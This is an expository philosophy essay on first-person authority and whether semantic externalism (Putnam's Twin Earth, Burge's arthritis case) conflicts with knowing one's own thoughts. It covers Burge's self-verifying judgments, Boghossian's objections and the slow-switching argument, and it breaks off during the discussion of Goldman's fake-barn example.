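# First-person authority: when reports about one's own current thoughts can be trusted

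## What first-person authority is and why it seems to conflict with externalism

First-person authority is the standing that a person's sincere statements about their own present mental states have over other people's statements about those states. If a woman says she is hoping for rain, people normally accept it and it would be odd to ask for her evidence, but if her neighbour says she is hoping for rain, it is reasonable to ask how he knows. Philosophers have long wanted to know what explains this difference. By the 1980s, externalism had also given them a reason to doubt that people know their own thoughts in the way that the practice of taking their word assumes. Externalism is the view that the content of many thoughts (what the person is thinking) depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings.

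### The parts of a self-report

Anna drinks from a glass and frowns, and someone asks what she is thinking. "I'm thinking that the water tastes of metal," she says. Her answer involves a thought about the water, a judgment that she is having this thought, and the sentence she speaks. Philosophers call the judgment second-order because it is about another thought. Ludwig (1994), in *First-Person Knowledge and Authority*, distinguishes the judgment from the sentence because a person can say something without believing it.

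A self-report can be wrong because the speaker misjudges her own state of mind. If Anna had said that she believes the water is safe, she might have been wrong about what she believes, and a friend who watches her buy bottled water every week might know it. A speaker can also choose the wrong words, either by saying "wine" when she means "water" or because she has a mistaken idea of what "metallic" means. Or she might be insincere, and have been thinking about something she would rather not mention. In *Is There Anything to the Authority Thesis?*, Barz (2018) lists much the same points as assumptions a hearer has to make before treating a self-report as beyond doubt, namely that the speaker is sincere, has made no slip of the tongue and is not confused about the concepts she is using.

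These failures are independent. A liar usually knows her own mind, and a person who misjudges her mood and then lies about it may tell the truth by accident. Authority belongs only to sincere statements, so evidence that people lie about their thoughts doesn't count against it, though evidence of sincere mistakes could.

### Authority, certainty and access

In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) describes first-person authority as a presumption. Hearers presume that a speaker is not mistaken when she says that she has a belief, hope or intention, but not when she describes somebody else's. Davidson allows that people make mistakes about what they believe and want, and that other people's evidence can sometimes overturn what they say.

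Philosophers have often claimed more than this. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, sorted the claims using a familiar analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. People are *infallible* about their mental states if believing that they are in a mental state guarantees that the belief is justified and true. They are *omniscient* about them if being in a mental state guarantees that they believe, with justification, that they are in it. *Indubitability* means that nobody could have any grounds for doubting the belief. *Incorrigibility* is weaker: others may have grounds for doubt, but they could never show that the person is wrong.

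Certainty can mean feeling sure or having the right to feel sure, and Alston thinks only the right supports a claim to knowledge. Small children, for example, often cannot imagine that their parents are mistaken, but feeling sure in this way does not make them better informed.

Alston's test case is an overprotective mother who keeps her daughter from going out in society because she fears a rival. The mother sincerely denies this and says she only wants to keep the girl from harm. If such a case is possible, all four strong claims fail for desires. The mother has a desire she doesn't know about, she is wrong about what moves her, other people have grounds for doubting her account, and they might show that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives a less dramatic example. Kate's therapist tells her that she resents her mother, and she believes him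 because she trusts him, but he is wrong. Kate's mistake comes from testimony, so a defender of infallibility can retreat to the much narrower claim that people are infallible about beliefs they form by introspection alone.

It is harder to be wrong about sensations, and Alston regards it as an open question whether we can be. Barz discusses an old example in which tormentors tell their victim that they are about to brand her with a red-hot poker, then press an ice cube against her stomach. She shouts that she is in pain. She may be right, but her tormentors have good reason to doubt her, so her report is not indubitable.

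None of this defeats a presumption. Davidson shows how odd the presumption is by comparing the speaker with an eyewitness. Courts stop trusting an eyewitness who turns out to be short-sighted or prejudiced, but when a person has been wrong about her own attitudes, her next report about them still carries special weight.

Authority also differs from two kinds of access that philosophers attribute to people, which Alex Byrne defines in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). A person has *privileged* access to her mental states if her beliefs about them are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other people's mental states. Usage varies a little, and the Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) includes everyday objects in the comparison. With privileged access, she is also generally better placed than other people to know her own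 states. She has *peculiar* access if she has a way of finding out about her mental states that she cannot use on anyone else.

Neither kind of access entails the other. Gilbert Ryle, whom Davidson discusses at length, thought that people learn about themselves the same way they learn about others, by noticing what they say and do, but have more evidence in their own case. That would make their access privileged but not peculiar. Access could also be peculiar without being privileged, for example if a person had an unreliable gauge that nobody else could read.

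Both kinds of access concern what a person knows, whereas authority, as Barz points out, concerns what she says and how her hearers should receive it. Access may well explain authority, but that needs an argument. Wright, Smith and Macdonald (2000), in *Knowing Our Own Minds*, add a feature they call salience, which is that we expect someone who has toothache or hopes for something to know it. This expectation is weaker than omniscience in roughly the way that authority is weaker than infallibility, since both hold by default but are not guaranteed.

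Stating the default exactly has proved difficult. One proposal is that a hearer may accept a self-report without positive evidence as long as he has no reason to doubt it. Barz objects that this is also true of reports about other people. If he visits a philosophy department and the first person he meets says that a colleague has collapsed with a stabbing pain in his chest, he thinks he may believe it, just as a tourist may believe a stranger's directions. Some epistemologists say that the tourist does have evidence, from long experience of people giving honest directions. But if hearers need such evidence for directions, they also need it for self-reports, which then have no advantage. Doyle, in *There's Something About Authority* (2021), answers that self-reports are special because a hearer can defeat the presumption in their favor only if he can explain how the speaker went wrong. Winokur,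 in *There Is Something to the Authority Thesis* (2022), argues that several definitions work, but Barz, in *Still Pessimistic about First-Person Authority* (2023), accepts none of them.

Barz's example contains only one report, though, and authority becomes apparent when two reports conflict. If the colleague says that he feels fine, his word about his own pain does and should outweigh the informant's, unless he seems to be hiding something. On Ludwig's comparative definition, hearers should give a speaker's sincere reports of her own mental states more weight as evidence than other people's reports of them. Barz considers comparative versions but sets them aside. He says that if they describe how people in fact treat self-reports, they belong to psychology, and if they describe reliability, they are really about beliefs. But Ludwig's version is about how hearers should treat reports, which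 makes it a claim about speech that psychology alone cannot settle. It probably does depend on what speakers know about themselves, which is a good reason to examine self-knowledge but not to drop the definition.

### Five kinds of self-report

How much weight a self-report deserves depends on what it is about. Anna could say any of the following.

| What she reports | Example |
|---|---|
| The content of a present thought | "My thought is that the water tastes of metal." |
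| Her attitude to that content | "I believe it. I'm not just wondering." |
| A standing belief, which she holds while thinking of other things | "I believe that lead is poisonous." |
| A past thought | "A minute ago I was thinking about the pipes." |
| The cause of a thought | "I thought of the pipes because of the taste." |

Reports of content look the safest. Barz finds only one sort of self-report, "I am thinking that p", that a hearer cannot rationally doubt once he grants that the speaker is sincere, has chosen the right words and is not confused. Here "thinking" means having the proposition p in mind, whether or not one accepts it. Nobody can judge that she is thinking that p without having p in mind, and the philosopher Tyler Burge based his 1988 account of self-knowledge on this feature. Barz sets such reports aside because they are only a tiny fraction of what people say about their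 minds.

An attitude is the way a person holds a content, for instance by believing it, doubting it, wanting it to be true or merely entertaining it. A person can more easily be wrong about her attitude than about its content. Davidson explains this by saying that attitudes are dispositions, which show themselves in various ways and over time, so what a person does next week can count against what she says she believes today. Some attitudes also depend on facts outside the mind. Anna cannot remember the plumber replacing the pipes unless he replaced them, and she has no special authority about whether he did.

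Most of a person's beliefs are not on her mind at any given moment. Ludwig thinks that nobody else can be as well placed as the thinker to say what she is consciously thinking now (her occurrent thoughts), but that this is not always true of her standing states, such as beliefs and desires she isn't currently thinking about. His psychiatrist might persuade him that he wants to kill his father, and he would then know it in the way he knows from his dentist that he has gum disease. Such cases are unusual because part of having a standing belief is being disposed to have the matching conscious thoughts, and they arise only when something blocks that disposition.

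Davidson limits first-person authority to the present tense. Anna may be the best witness to what she was thinking a minute ago, but she depends on memory, which can fail without her noticing.

First-person authority does not extend in the same way to the causes of one's thoughts. Davidson gives the example of someone who claims to have noticed that the house is on fire. She has authority on whether she believes the house is on fire, but not on whether it is. He describes responsibility as "mixed and complex" on the question of how the fire caused her belief. The best-known experiments in which people misreport their own minds concern causes of this kind, and according to the encyclopedia's entry on self-knowledge, they do not undermine reports of current states.

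People often combine these kinds of report in ordinary talk. A man who says "I moved out because I thought the neighbours disliked me" reports a past thought, its content, his attitude to it and its effect on what he did. Believing him about the content of the thought does not give someone a reason to believe that it led him to move out.

### Twin Earth

The case for externalism began with the meanings of words. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam attacked two assumptions that he thought nearly everyone had made together. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, one that doesn't require anything to exist except the person in it. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both hold, two people in the same psychological state must use the word for the same things.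 Putnam tried to describe two people who are in the same psychological state but use a word for different things.

Putnam asks the reader to imagine Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where some people speak English. But the liquid that fills its lakes and rivers, falls as rain and quenches thirst is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell it from water by looking or tasting. A visitor from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same thing on both planets, but would drop that assumption after analysing the liquid.

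Putnam then moves the story back to about 1750, when nobody on either planet could do that chemistry. Oscar1 on Earth and his counterpart Oscar2 on Twin Earth can be duplicates in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. (They could not be exact duplicates, because human bodies consist largely of water, but using a different liquid or a metal in the example would avoid this problem.) Their psychological states, in the sense that concerns only what is inside them, are the same, yet Oscar1 uses "water" to talk about H2O and Oscar2 uses it to talk about XYZ. So at least one of the two assumptions must be given up.

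Putnam argues that someone who explains a word like "water" by pointing at a glass and saying "this is water" means that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as this. Scientists may take a long time to discover what makes something the same liquid, but it was the same liquid before they found out. On this view XYZ was never water, even if a traveller in 1750 would have called it that. This is Putnam's answer to a sceptic who might say that in 1750 the word covered both liquids and that chemists narrowed it later.

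Putnam also observed that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two were the same. Yet the word "elm" still meant elms when he used it, because other people in his community could tell the trees apart. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

Davidson extends this conclusion from words to thoughts. He argues that if people can usually say what they think, and the meaning of what they say depends on things outside them, then what they think depends on those things too. Oscar1 thinks that water is wet. Oscar2 has a thought that he would express in the same words, but it is about something other than water.

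### The arthritis case

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, reached a similar result without imagining another planet or an unknown liquid. According to his externalism, which he calls anti-individualism, the content of a person's thoughts depends on how other people use words.

The argument starts with an ordinary patient who has many beliefs about his arthritis. He thinks he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. He also thinks it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

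Burge then imagines that the same man had grown up in a community that uses the word differently. His body has the same history, he has the same pains, and he hears and utters the same words at the same times, right up to his visit to the doctor. But in this community doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh, so he uses the word correctly when he says he has arthritis in the thigh.

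The last step concerns the man's thoughts in the second situation, where his word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis and he has no other word that does. It is hard to see how he could have acquired the notion of arthritis. So he does not think that he has arthritis in his thigh, whereas in the first situation he falsely thought that he did. The content of his thoughts differs between the two situations, even though everything inside him is the same.

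The argument depends on the claim that the first patient, who half understands the word, really was thinking about arthritis. His reaction to the doctor supports this claim. If he had a private notion covering joints and thighs, and was wrong only about which word goes with it, he would not need to change his mind about his leg, but he does. The case also applies much more widely than Putnam's example of the liquid, since people only partly understand a great many of the words they use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives an example from actual usage. "Chicory" and "endive" swap their references between American and British English, so an American and a Briton who cannot tell the two salad greens apart may be alike inside and still have different greens in mind when they praise chicory.

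The encyclopedia lists John Searle, Noam Chomsky, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal among those who reject these arguments. Others, including Ned Block, David Chalmers and Frank Jackson, accept that some content depends on surroundings but posit a second, "narrow" kind that does not. One way to understand narrow content is as a rule that gives the ordinary content a thought would have in each environment. The two Oscars share a rule that gives water on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Knowing the narrow content of one's own thoughts seems to raise no special difficulty. It is less clear whether this would protect the authority of ordinary self-reports, because when Anna says that she is thinking about water, she is reporting the ordinary content of her thought.

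### The apparent conflict

What a person is thinking depends partly on surroundings she may know very little about. Yet she seems to know what she is thinking without examining them.

Philosophers call this sort of knowledge armchair knowledge, meaning knowledge gained without investigating the outside world. Compatibilists hold that people can have armchair knowledge of their own thoughts even if externalism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. An incompatibilist need not reject externalism. Most writers think a real conflict would count against externalism, but some would give up armchair knowledge of one's own thoughts instead.

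The Oscars show why the worry is substantive. Asked in 1750 what he is thinking, Oscar1 says "that water is wet". Oscar2 gives the same answer but is reporting a different thought. As Davidson puts the worry, which he does not in the end share, neither of them has any clue, inside or outside, to which of the two thoughts is his. If knowing something requires being able to tell it from the alternatives, neither Oscar seems to know what he thinks.

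This threatens some parts of self-knowledge more than others. Whichever planet he is on, Oscar1 can still tell that he believes something and does not merely wonder about it. The problem is with reports of content, which had seemed the safest kind. The problem also affects peculiar access before privileged access, a point the encyclopedia takes from Byrne. If Oscar1 had to learn about his surroundings to know his thought, he would lose a special way of knowing it, but he might still know it better than his neighbours do.

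Incompatibilists have developed the worry into two arguments. One is about a person who moves between the planets without noticing, and the other is that externalism would let people prove facts about the outside world by reflection alone. In its simplest form, however, the conflict rests on the assumption that to know what one is thinking, one must also know the outside facts that make the thought the one it is. Burge accepts that there are such facts but denies that a thinker has to know them.

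## Burge's judgments that make themselves true

Burge set out his reply in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988). He starts from Descartes's cogito, in which a thinker trying to doubt everything finds that he cannot be wrong in judging that he exists. Burge thinks some longer judgments are safe for a similar reason and reveal more about the thinker's mind. One of his examples, quoted in the lecture notes *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004), is "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration".

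Burge uses the term "basic self-knowledge" for the knowledge that such judgments express. According to the notes, a judgment that one is in a certain mental state belongs to this class if and only if making the judgment makes it true. Burge holds that these judgments are knowledge and that people don't reach them by ordinary empirical investigation. He also thinks they reveal more about how people know their own attitudes than philosophers had generally supposed.

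### Why the judgment cannot be false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Burge's idea with the judgment "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." The judgment's truth follows in a few steps.

1. Suppose that Anna makes this judgment.
2. In making it, she ascribes to herself a thought with a particular content, that water is wet. She cannot do this without having that content in mind.
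3. "Thinking" here means only having a content in mind. Anna need not believe that water is wet.
4. So Anna is thinking that water is wet.
5. The judgment claims only that she is now thinking this.
6. So the judgment is true.

This depends on whom the judgment is about and what it says about her, not on Anna's being attentive or unusually honest with herself. If Anna judges that Bob is thinking that water is wet, she must again have the content in mind, but she will be wrong if Bob is asleep. If she judges that she is *not* thinking that water is wet, she makes her own judgment false. The reasoning also works for judgments with more layers, such as "I am thinking that I am thinking that water is wet".

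Anna's judgment is infallible but, as the encyclopedia points out, not indubitable, because she could make it and still question whether it is right. She may also have many other thoughts at the same time, some of them unconscious, that the judgment does not cover, so a Freudian can accept the whole derivation.

Burge held that the words "with this very thought" make the judgment refer to itself, so it cannot fail to pick out the thought it is about. T. Parent, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects in a supplement called *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* that self-reference ties the judgment to itself and not to the simpler thought that water is wet. He proposes dropping the phrase and relying on the judgment's structure. Nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet", and if thoughts have parts in a similar way, nobody can think the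 whole without thinking the part. The second step of the derivation relies on this version. Burge's account loses little by the change, although his phrase makes clear that Anna is talking about the thought she is having now and not one she had a moment ago.

### How the surroundings fix both contents at once

The derivation doesn't mention Anna's surroundings, but it must still be valid if externalism is true. Suppose Oscar1's thought is about water because H2O fills the lakes and rivers around him. When he judges that he is thinking that water is wet, he uses the concept of water he got from those lakes and rivers, because he has no separate concepts for describing his thoughts. So the facts that give his thought its content give the same content to the part of his judgment that describes the thought. Oscar2 makes his judgment in the same words but uses a concept he got from XYZ, and his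 judgment correctly describes a thought about XYZ.

Neither man can tell by reflection alone whether his lakes contain H2O or XYZ, but neither is wrong about what he is thinking. To make the mistake the incompatibilist fears, Oscar1 would have to think a thought about XYZ while ascribing to himself a thought about H2O. He can't do this in a single act of thinking, because he thinks the thought in the act of ascribing it to himself.

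Burge's judgments contain the thoughts they are about, so they always match those thoughts. A fuel gauge, by contrast, is separate from the tank and can show "full" when the tank is empty. If people knew their thoughts through an inner gauge, a change in their surroundings might alter the thoughts without changing the reading.

Later writers treat this as the centre of his reply. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* summarizes it as the claim that the same external factors determine the contents of our thoughts and of our judgments about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* adds that when someone ascribes a thought to herself, any conditions externalism sets for thinking that thought must already be met. According to *Externalism and Authoritative Self-Knowledge* (1998), Burge holds that a thinker's right to such self-knowledge is neutral on whether her thoughts depend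 on anything beyond her body.

### Conditions a thinker need not know about

Burge claims that Oscar1 need not know the outside facts on which his thought depends. He defends this by comparing self-knowledge with perception, where he thinks it is a mistake to demand "knowledge of the conditions that make such knowledge possible". A woman who sees a barn knows that it is a barn because her eyes work, the light is normal and the area isn't full of fake barn fronts, but she need not have checked any of these conditions.

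In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, the best-known criticism of Burge's account, Boghossian (1989) grants Burge that anyone can see that a coin is round without knowing about the arrangement of molecules at its edge that makes it round. His own argument concerns a coin's value. Americans can tell a dime by looking at it only because its value is stamped on it. If all coins looked exactly alike and were worth five or ten cents depending on which mint struck them, nobody could discover a coin's value by examining it. He argues that if externalism is true, the content of a thought likewise depends on the thought's relations to other things, so looking inward would not reveal it.

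Boghossian thinks the difficulty would remain even if externalism were false. Many philosophers who explain content by what goes on inside a person say a thought is about water rather than gin because of its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. A thinker could not see a thought's causal role by looking inward either.

This is a good argument against the idea that people know their thoughts by inner observation, an idea Burge also rejects. On his account, Anna thinks a thought and in the same act judges that she is thinking it, without having to examine it to work out its content. According to the 2004 notes, Burge finds two differences between this and perception. First, the things people perceive are only contingently related to their judgments about them, so they can mistake one thing for another, but in basic self-knowledge they can't misidentify the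 thought. Second, several people can perceive the same object equally well, but nobody else can know Anna's thought by thinking it as hers.

Burge still has to answer the objection that Oscar1 must be able to distinguish his thought from Oscar2's. This requirement is part of the slow-switching argument, and it goes beyond knowing the conditions that make a thought possible.

### Entertaining a thought and committing oneself to it

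Thinking can mean merely having a content in mind, but when people ask what someone thinks, they usually want to know what she accepts. Burge's examples of basic self-knowledge include both kinds of thinking, and he later called them *pure* and *impure* cogito cases. A pure case, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "I am now entertaining the thought that water is wet", because thinking it is enough to make it true. An impure case is "I am hereby thinking that writing requires concentration", where "thinking" means committing oneself to the view.

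"Hereby" works as it does in "I hereby promise", where the speaker promises by saying that she does. But the act can fail. A juror who wants to go home might say to himself "I hereby judge that she is guilty", feel that he has made up his mind, and then find at the vote that he has not. He had the content in mind and thought he endorsed it, but he never committed himself to it. The derivation fails in his case because the judgment is true only if he commits himself to the content, and he can have the content in mind without doing so.

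Burge nevertheless counts impure cases as self-verifying because, in their normal use, the thinker makes the commitment by making the judgment. His use of "self-verifying" therefore covers some judgments that can be false, which is reasonable as long as nobody infers infallibility from the word. The juror's use is not normal, and most people who conclude "yes, I judge that she is guilty" do judge it. But the juror could not have detected the failure by following the derivation.

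Even a commitment that succeeds may not amount to belief. In *Cogito and Moore*, Barnett treats at least some judgments as acts that resemble assertions made in one's head. A person can make such a judgment at will, but she can't believe at will. If someone offered her a cash prize for believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, she could repeatedly affirm it to herself and still believe that the capital is Canberra. On Barnett's view, "I hereby judge that p" could be true of her while "I believe that p" was false.

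### Where the guarantee stops

Anna's reports about the water and the pipes show how little of ordinary self-report the derivation covers.

When Anna says she is thinking that the water tastes of metal, she reports the content of a present thought. She cannot be wrong if the thought she reports is the one she thinks in making the report. Boghossian stresses that this condition is strict. The guarantee does not cover "I just now thought that writing requires concentration", because someone could judge this without having had the thought, however short the interval. Yet people usually notice a thought after it has occurred. Someone thinks "If she says that one more time, I'm leaving", and is then aware of having thought it. The first thought was not part of a judgment about it. Anna's answer is probably like this, since she was frowning at the taste before anyone asked her. The derivation guarantees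 her answer only if she means to report the thought as she has it again while answering.

Her report that she was thinking about the pipes a minute ago is even further from making itself true, because she can make the report without having had the earlier thought.

Anna could be wrong when she says she believes the water tastes of metal and isn't just wondering whether it does, because she must have the content in mind to say this but need not believe it. Boghossian makes the same point about desire and fear, and it holds even for a fear she reports while she seems to be feeling it. He explains that a person can make it true that she is entertaining a thought by judging that she is, but can't give herself a sudden want or a moment of fright this way. Anna can also judge that she has a standing belief, such as that lead is poisonous, when she doesn't have it.

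The guarantee does not cover judgments about what caused a thought. To judge that she thought of the pipes because of the taste, Anna must have both the pipes and the taste in mind, but this does not show that one thought led to the other.

Burge's answer to externalism also applies to judgments that his guarantee doesn't cover. Suppose Oscar1 judges that he believes that water is wet. He might be wrong about this. But if he does have the belief, he will not have mistaken a belief about XYZ for one about H2O, because he uses the same concept in the belief and in his judgment about it. His surroundings therefore add no new way of being wrong about his present attitudes, though they might add one for past thoughts, since his concepts could have changed in the meantime.

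### Are there too few of these judgments?

Boghossian objects that Burge explains an unusual kind of self-knowledge and leaves out the normal kind. People know directly and with authority what they believe, want and fear, and what they thought a second ago, but none of these judgments is self-verifying. It doesn't help to reply that a passing thought would have been part of a self-verifying judgment if the thinker had made one, because she knows what she thought without having made one.

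Burge's defenders can reply that he was answering the incompatibilists, and that one example of armchair knowledge is enough to refute them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this as Burge's main aim, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never claimed that all authoritative self-knowledge consists of judgments that make themselves true.

Both points are true, but they don't fully answer the complaint. According to the 2004 notes, Burge seems to assume through much of the paper that an explanation of basic self-knowledge is an explanation of self-knowledge in general, though he is more cautious in a footnote. He did say that his examples would illuminate our knowledge of our attitudes. Boghossian is right to object to that larger claim, and Burge partly concedes this in later work, where he explains knowledge of beliefs and other attitudes by the part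 it plays in critical reasoning. Sawyer (2019) gives the conscious thought a more modest role. She holds that a self-ascription is authoritative when it rests on a conscious, occurrent thought and so partially represents an underlying state of mind, which allows for authority without complete security.

A related objection is that Burge may have explained how Anna knows that her belief is about the water's metallic taste, but not how she knows that it is a belief and not a doubt. If she merely entertains the thought, there is no further attitude for her to mistake. If she says "I hereby judge", she normally takes up the attitude in reporting it. But the 1988 account does not explain how she knows that she believes, hopes or fears something.

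Externalism probably doesn't create this gap, though, since the two Oscars differ only in the content of their thoughts. We need to explain how a person tells her beliefs from her doubts whichever theory of content we accept. So the objection shows that Burge's account of self-knowledge is incomplete, but it gives very little support to incompatibilism.

### Is guaranteed truth enough for knowledge?

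"I am here now" is true whenever anyone thinks it. A passenger who wakes up on a night train can correctly judge that he is here now even if he has no idea where he is. If Anna's judgment about her thought is true in the same trivial way, it may not be worth calling knowledge.

Boghossian accepts that "I am here now" is justified as soon as someone thinks it, without evidence, but he argues that self-knowledge is different. People can pay more or less attention to their thoughts. Some adults describe their inner states better than others do, and most adults do it better than children. Everyone is sometimes ignorant or mistaken about their own mind. Boghossian concludes that knowing one's thoughts is what he calls a cognitive achievement, which depends on being in a good position to gather evidence.

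According to the 2004 notes, there is very little argument for the assumption behind this, that knowledge without empirical evidence would have to be complete and free of error, and it is unclear where ordinary a priori knowledge would fit. For example, people can do sums in their heads without observing anything, yet they improve with practice, do better when they concentrate and still get some sums wrong. Boghossian's observations are also about self-knowledge in general, so they could all be correct even if "I am thinking that water is wet" were an exception.

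A harder objection to answer is that a belief can be guaranteed to be true and still be a lucky guess. Suppose a student guesses that a complicated mathematical statement is true, and it happens to be a theorem. Her belief could not have been false, because theorems are necessarily true, but she doesn't know that the statement is true. To count as knowledge, Anna's judgment needs something that the student's guess lacks.

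The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement lists several candidates. Some philosophers appeal to reliability, which does separate the two cases. The student might well have been wrong if she had guessed about a different statement, whereas "I am thinking that..." comes out true whatever content Anna puts in the gap. Others point out that the same concepts occur in the thought and in the judgment about it. Another suggestion is that the judgment is knowledge if the thinker is aware, as she makes it, that it makes itself true. That awareness may well be enough, but it shouldn't be required, since few people have worked through the derivation. Burge's own answer in 1988 was that the justification lies in "the character and function of the self-evaluating judgements", and he later developed a theory of warrant to support it.

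Barnett offers a more exact account of how such a judgment can be reasonable without evidence. For any number, "I am now thinking of that number" is true if someone judges it. Before she picks a number, however, she has no evidence that she is thinking of 36 and not of some other number. She might find evidence by introspection afterwards, but by then it is too late to have been her reason. Barnett's solution is to treat judging as an act and ask how it will turn out if she performs it. If her only aim is to judge truly and avoid judging falsely, it is rational for her to judge that p when

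Pr(T ‖ J(p)) × v(T) ≥ −Pr(F ‖ J(p)) × v(F).

J(p) is the act of judging that p, T is the outcome in which that judgment is true, and F is the outcome in which it is false. The double bar can be read as "if". The value of judging truly, v(T), is positive, and the value of judging falsely, v(F), is negative.

Suppose that a false judgment is three times as bad as a true one is good, so that v(T) is 1 and v(F) is −3. If she judges that it will rain, her chance of being right is the chance of rain, so she should make the judgment only if that chance is at least 75 per cent. Beforehand, the chance that she is thinking of 36 may be only one in a thousand, but if she judges that she is thinking of 36, her chance of being right is 1. The left side of the formula is then 1 and the right side is 0, so the judgment is rational.

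This helps Burge, because it shows that a judgment can be reasonable without being based on evidence or being a guess. But the same reasoning doesn't extend to judgments about one's ordinary beliefs. Barnett considers an attempt to extend it, loosely adapted from Burge's remarks, that uses judgments such as "It will rain, and I believe that it will rain". Someone with good evidence of rain can reasonably affirm both halves together, since affirming that it will rain makes it likely that she believes it. It doesn't follow that she can reasonably believe the second half by itself.

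Barnett rejects the inference with the case of Robin, who has good evidence that it will rain and good evidence that he will never affirm a two-part statement with six negations in a row in one of its parts. Robin could reasonably affirm that it will not not not not not not rain and that he will affirm such a statement. The six negations cancel out, so the first part means that it will rain, and affirming the whole statement makes the second part true. But unless he affirms the whole statement, his evidence suggests that the second part is false, and he should not believe that part by itself. A person may therefore have good reason to affirm a claim as a whole without having good reason to believe everything that follows from it.

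In *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, McCullagh (2002) thinks that Burge makes self-knowledge too easy. On Burge's account, a person could fail to know her present conscious thought only if she were unable to think it while ascribing it to herself, and almost everyone can do that. But people sometimes say that a speaker doesn't know what he is saying, and they seem to be right. In McCullagh's example, from Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, Perry Smith is planning a robbery and says that "the ineffable happens", apparently thinking that "ineffable" means something like "unexpected". His partner complains that Perry uses fancy words that he only half understands.

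McCullagh proposes that different acts require different kinds of self-knowledge, rather than concluding that Burge's idea is useless. Perry knows enough to state that the ineffable happens, but not enough to express a belief with that content, because the belief he is trying to express is that the unexpected happens. This fits well with Burge's own example of the arthritis patient, who knows what he thinks, in Burge's sense, but understands it badly. When he judges that he is thinking that he has arthritis in his thigh, he is right about his thought, although he doesn't properly understand what arthritis is.

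Whether the comparison with the night train holds depends on how much Oscar1 can learn about his own thought from the word "water". The passenger can use "here" correctly to pick out a place and still have to ask the guard where he is. Burge can say that Oscar1 is better off because he thinks the thought itself and can go on to reason with it, rather than just pointing to it from outside as "whatever I am thinking". The incompatibilist answers that "water" is no more informative than "here" for someone who could not tell water from XYZ, and that this would become obvious if Oscar1 were to travel.

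## The slow-switching argument

Suppose that Oscar1, from here on Oscar, does travel. One night, secret agents carry him in his sleep from Earth to Twin Earth and leave him in a bed exactly like his own. He wakes up, drinks a glass of XYZ and goes to work. Everything looks and tastes the same to him, and for years he has no idea that he was moved. Burge discussed cases like this in 1988. Philosophers call them slow-switching cases because the traveller's thoughts do not change on the night he moves.

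Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, describes how the meaning of the traveller's words changes. On his first morning Oscar points to some XYZ and says "That's water". He is wrong, because by "water" he still means the liquid he grew up with. Several years later he says the same thing and is right, because he has drunk XYZ, washed in it and talked about it with people who call it "water", and has come to mean what they mean.

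| When | Where Oscar is | What he means by "water" | "That's water", said of a glass in front of him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Earth | H2O | True |
| The next morning | Twin Earth | H2O | False |
| Several years later | Twin Earth | XYZ | True |

Nobody can say exactly when the meaning changes, and the result may be more complicated than the last row suggests. In a chapter of Nuccetelli's *New Essays on Semantic Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2003), Kevin Falvey imagines a traveller called Gloria who says, after her move, "I always take my scotch with water". She has learned this about herself about equally from both liquids, so Falvey thinks her word "water" may express a broader concept that is true of both.

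Most writers choose between two simpler outcomes. Either Oscar loses his old concept when he gains the new one, or he ends up with both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* calls these conceptual replacement and conceptual addition. Which one occurs matters a good deal when he tries to recall what he used to think. The argument about his present thoughts requires only that some of them are now about XYZ, or "twin water", although he would once have used the same words for thoughts about water.

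### From not telling apart to not knowing

Incompatibilists use the case to argue as follows.

1. Oscar cannot tell by reflection alone whether he is thinking that water is wet or that twin water is wet.
2. To know what he is thinking, he must be able to tell these thoughts apart.
3. So Oscar does not know by reflection alone what he is thinking.

An externalist can hardly deny the first claim, and Burge accepts it. Oscar's two thoughts feel the same to him, he puts them into the same words, and they lead him to do the same things. The dispute is about whether knowing a thought requires being able to tell it from its twin.

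In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian first considers a version of the argument that involves no travel, and rejects it as too quick. A shopkeeper can know by looking that she has a dime in her hand, even if she has not checked the area for counterfeiters and could not distinguish a dime from every imaginable fake. But if there is a lot of counterfeit money nearby, she doesn't know that her coin is a dime, even if it is one. Boghossian has his traveller shuttle between the planets so that the thoughts that could be confused with the current one are, like the nearby counterfeits, real possibilities and not just imaginable ones.

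Boghossian thinks it makes no difference that Oscar has never heard of Twin Earth, because the shopkeeper need not have heard of the counterfeits either. An objection is that if Oscar has lost his old concept, he cannot even formulate the possibility he is supposed to rule out. Boghossian replies that someone with no concept of counterfeit money would still have to be able to rule out that her coin was counterfeit before she could know it was genuine.

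### Barns and relevant alternatives

The standard example of this kind of ignorance comes from Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry is driving through the country, points to a barn and says "That's a barn". In an ordinary district, he knows it is one. But suppose the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road. Henry happens to have pointed to a real barn, and his eyesight is normal, but most people who hear the story say he doesn't know it is a barn.

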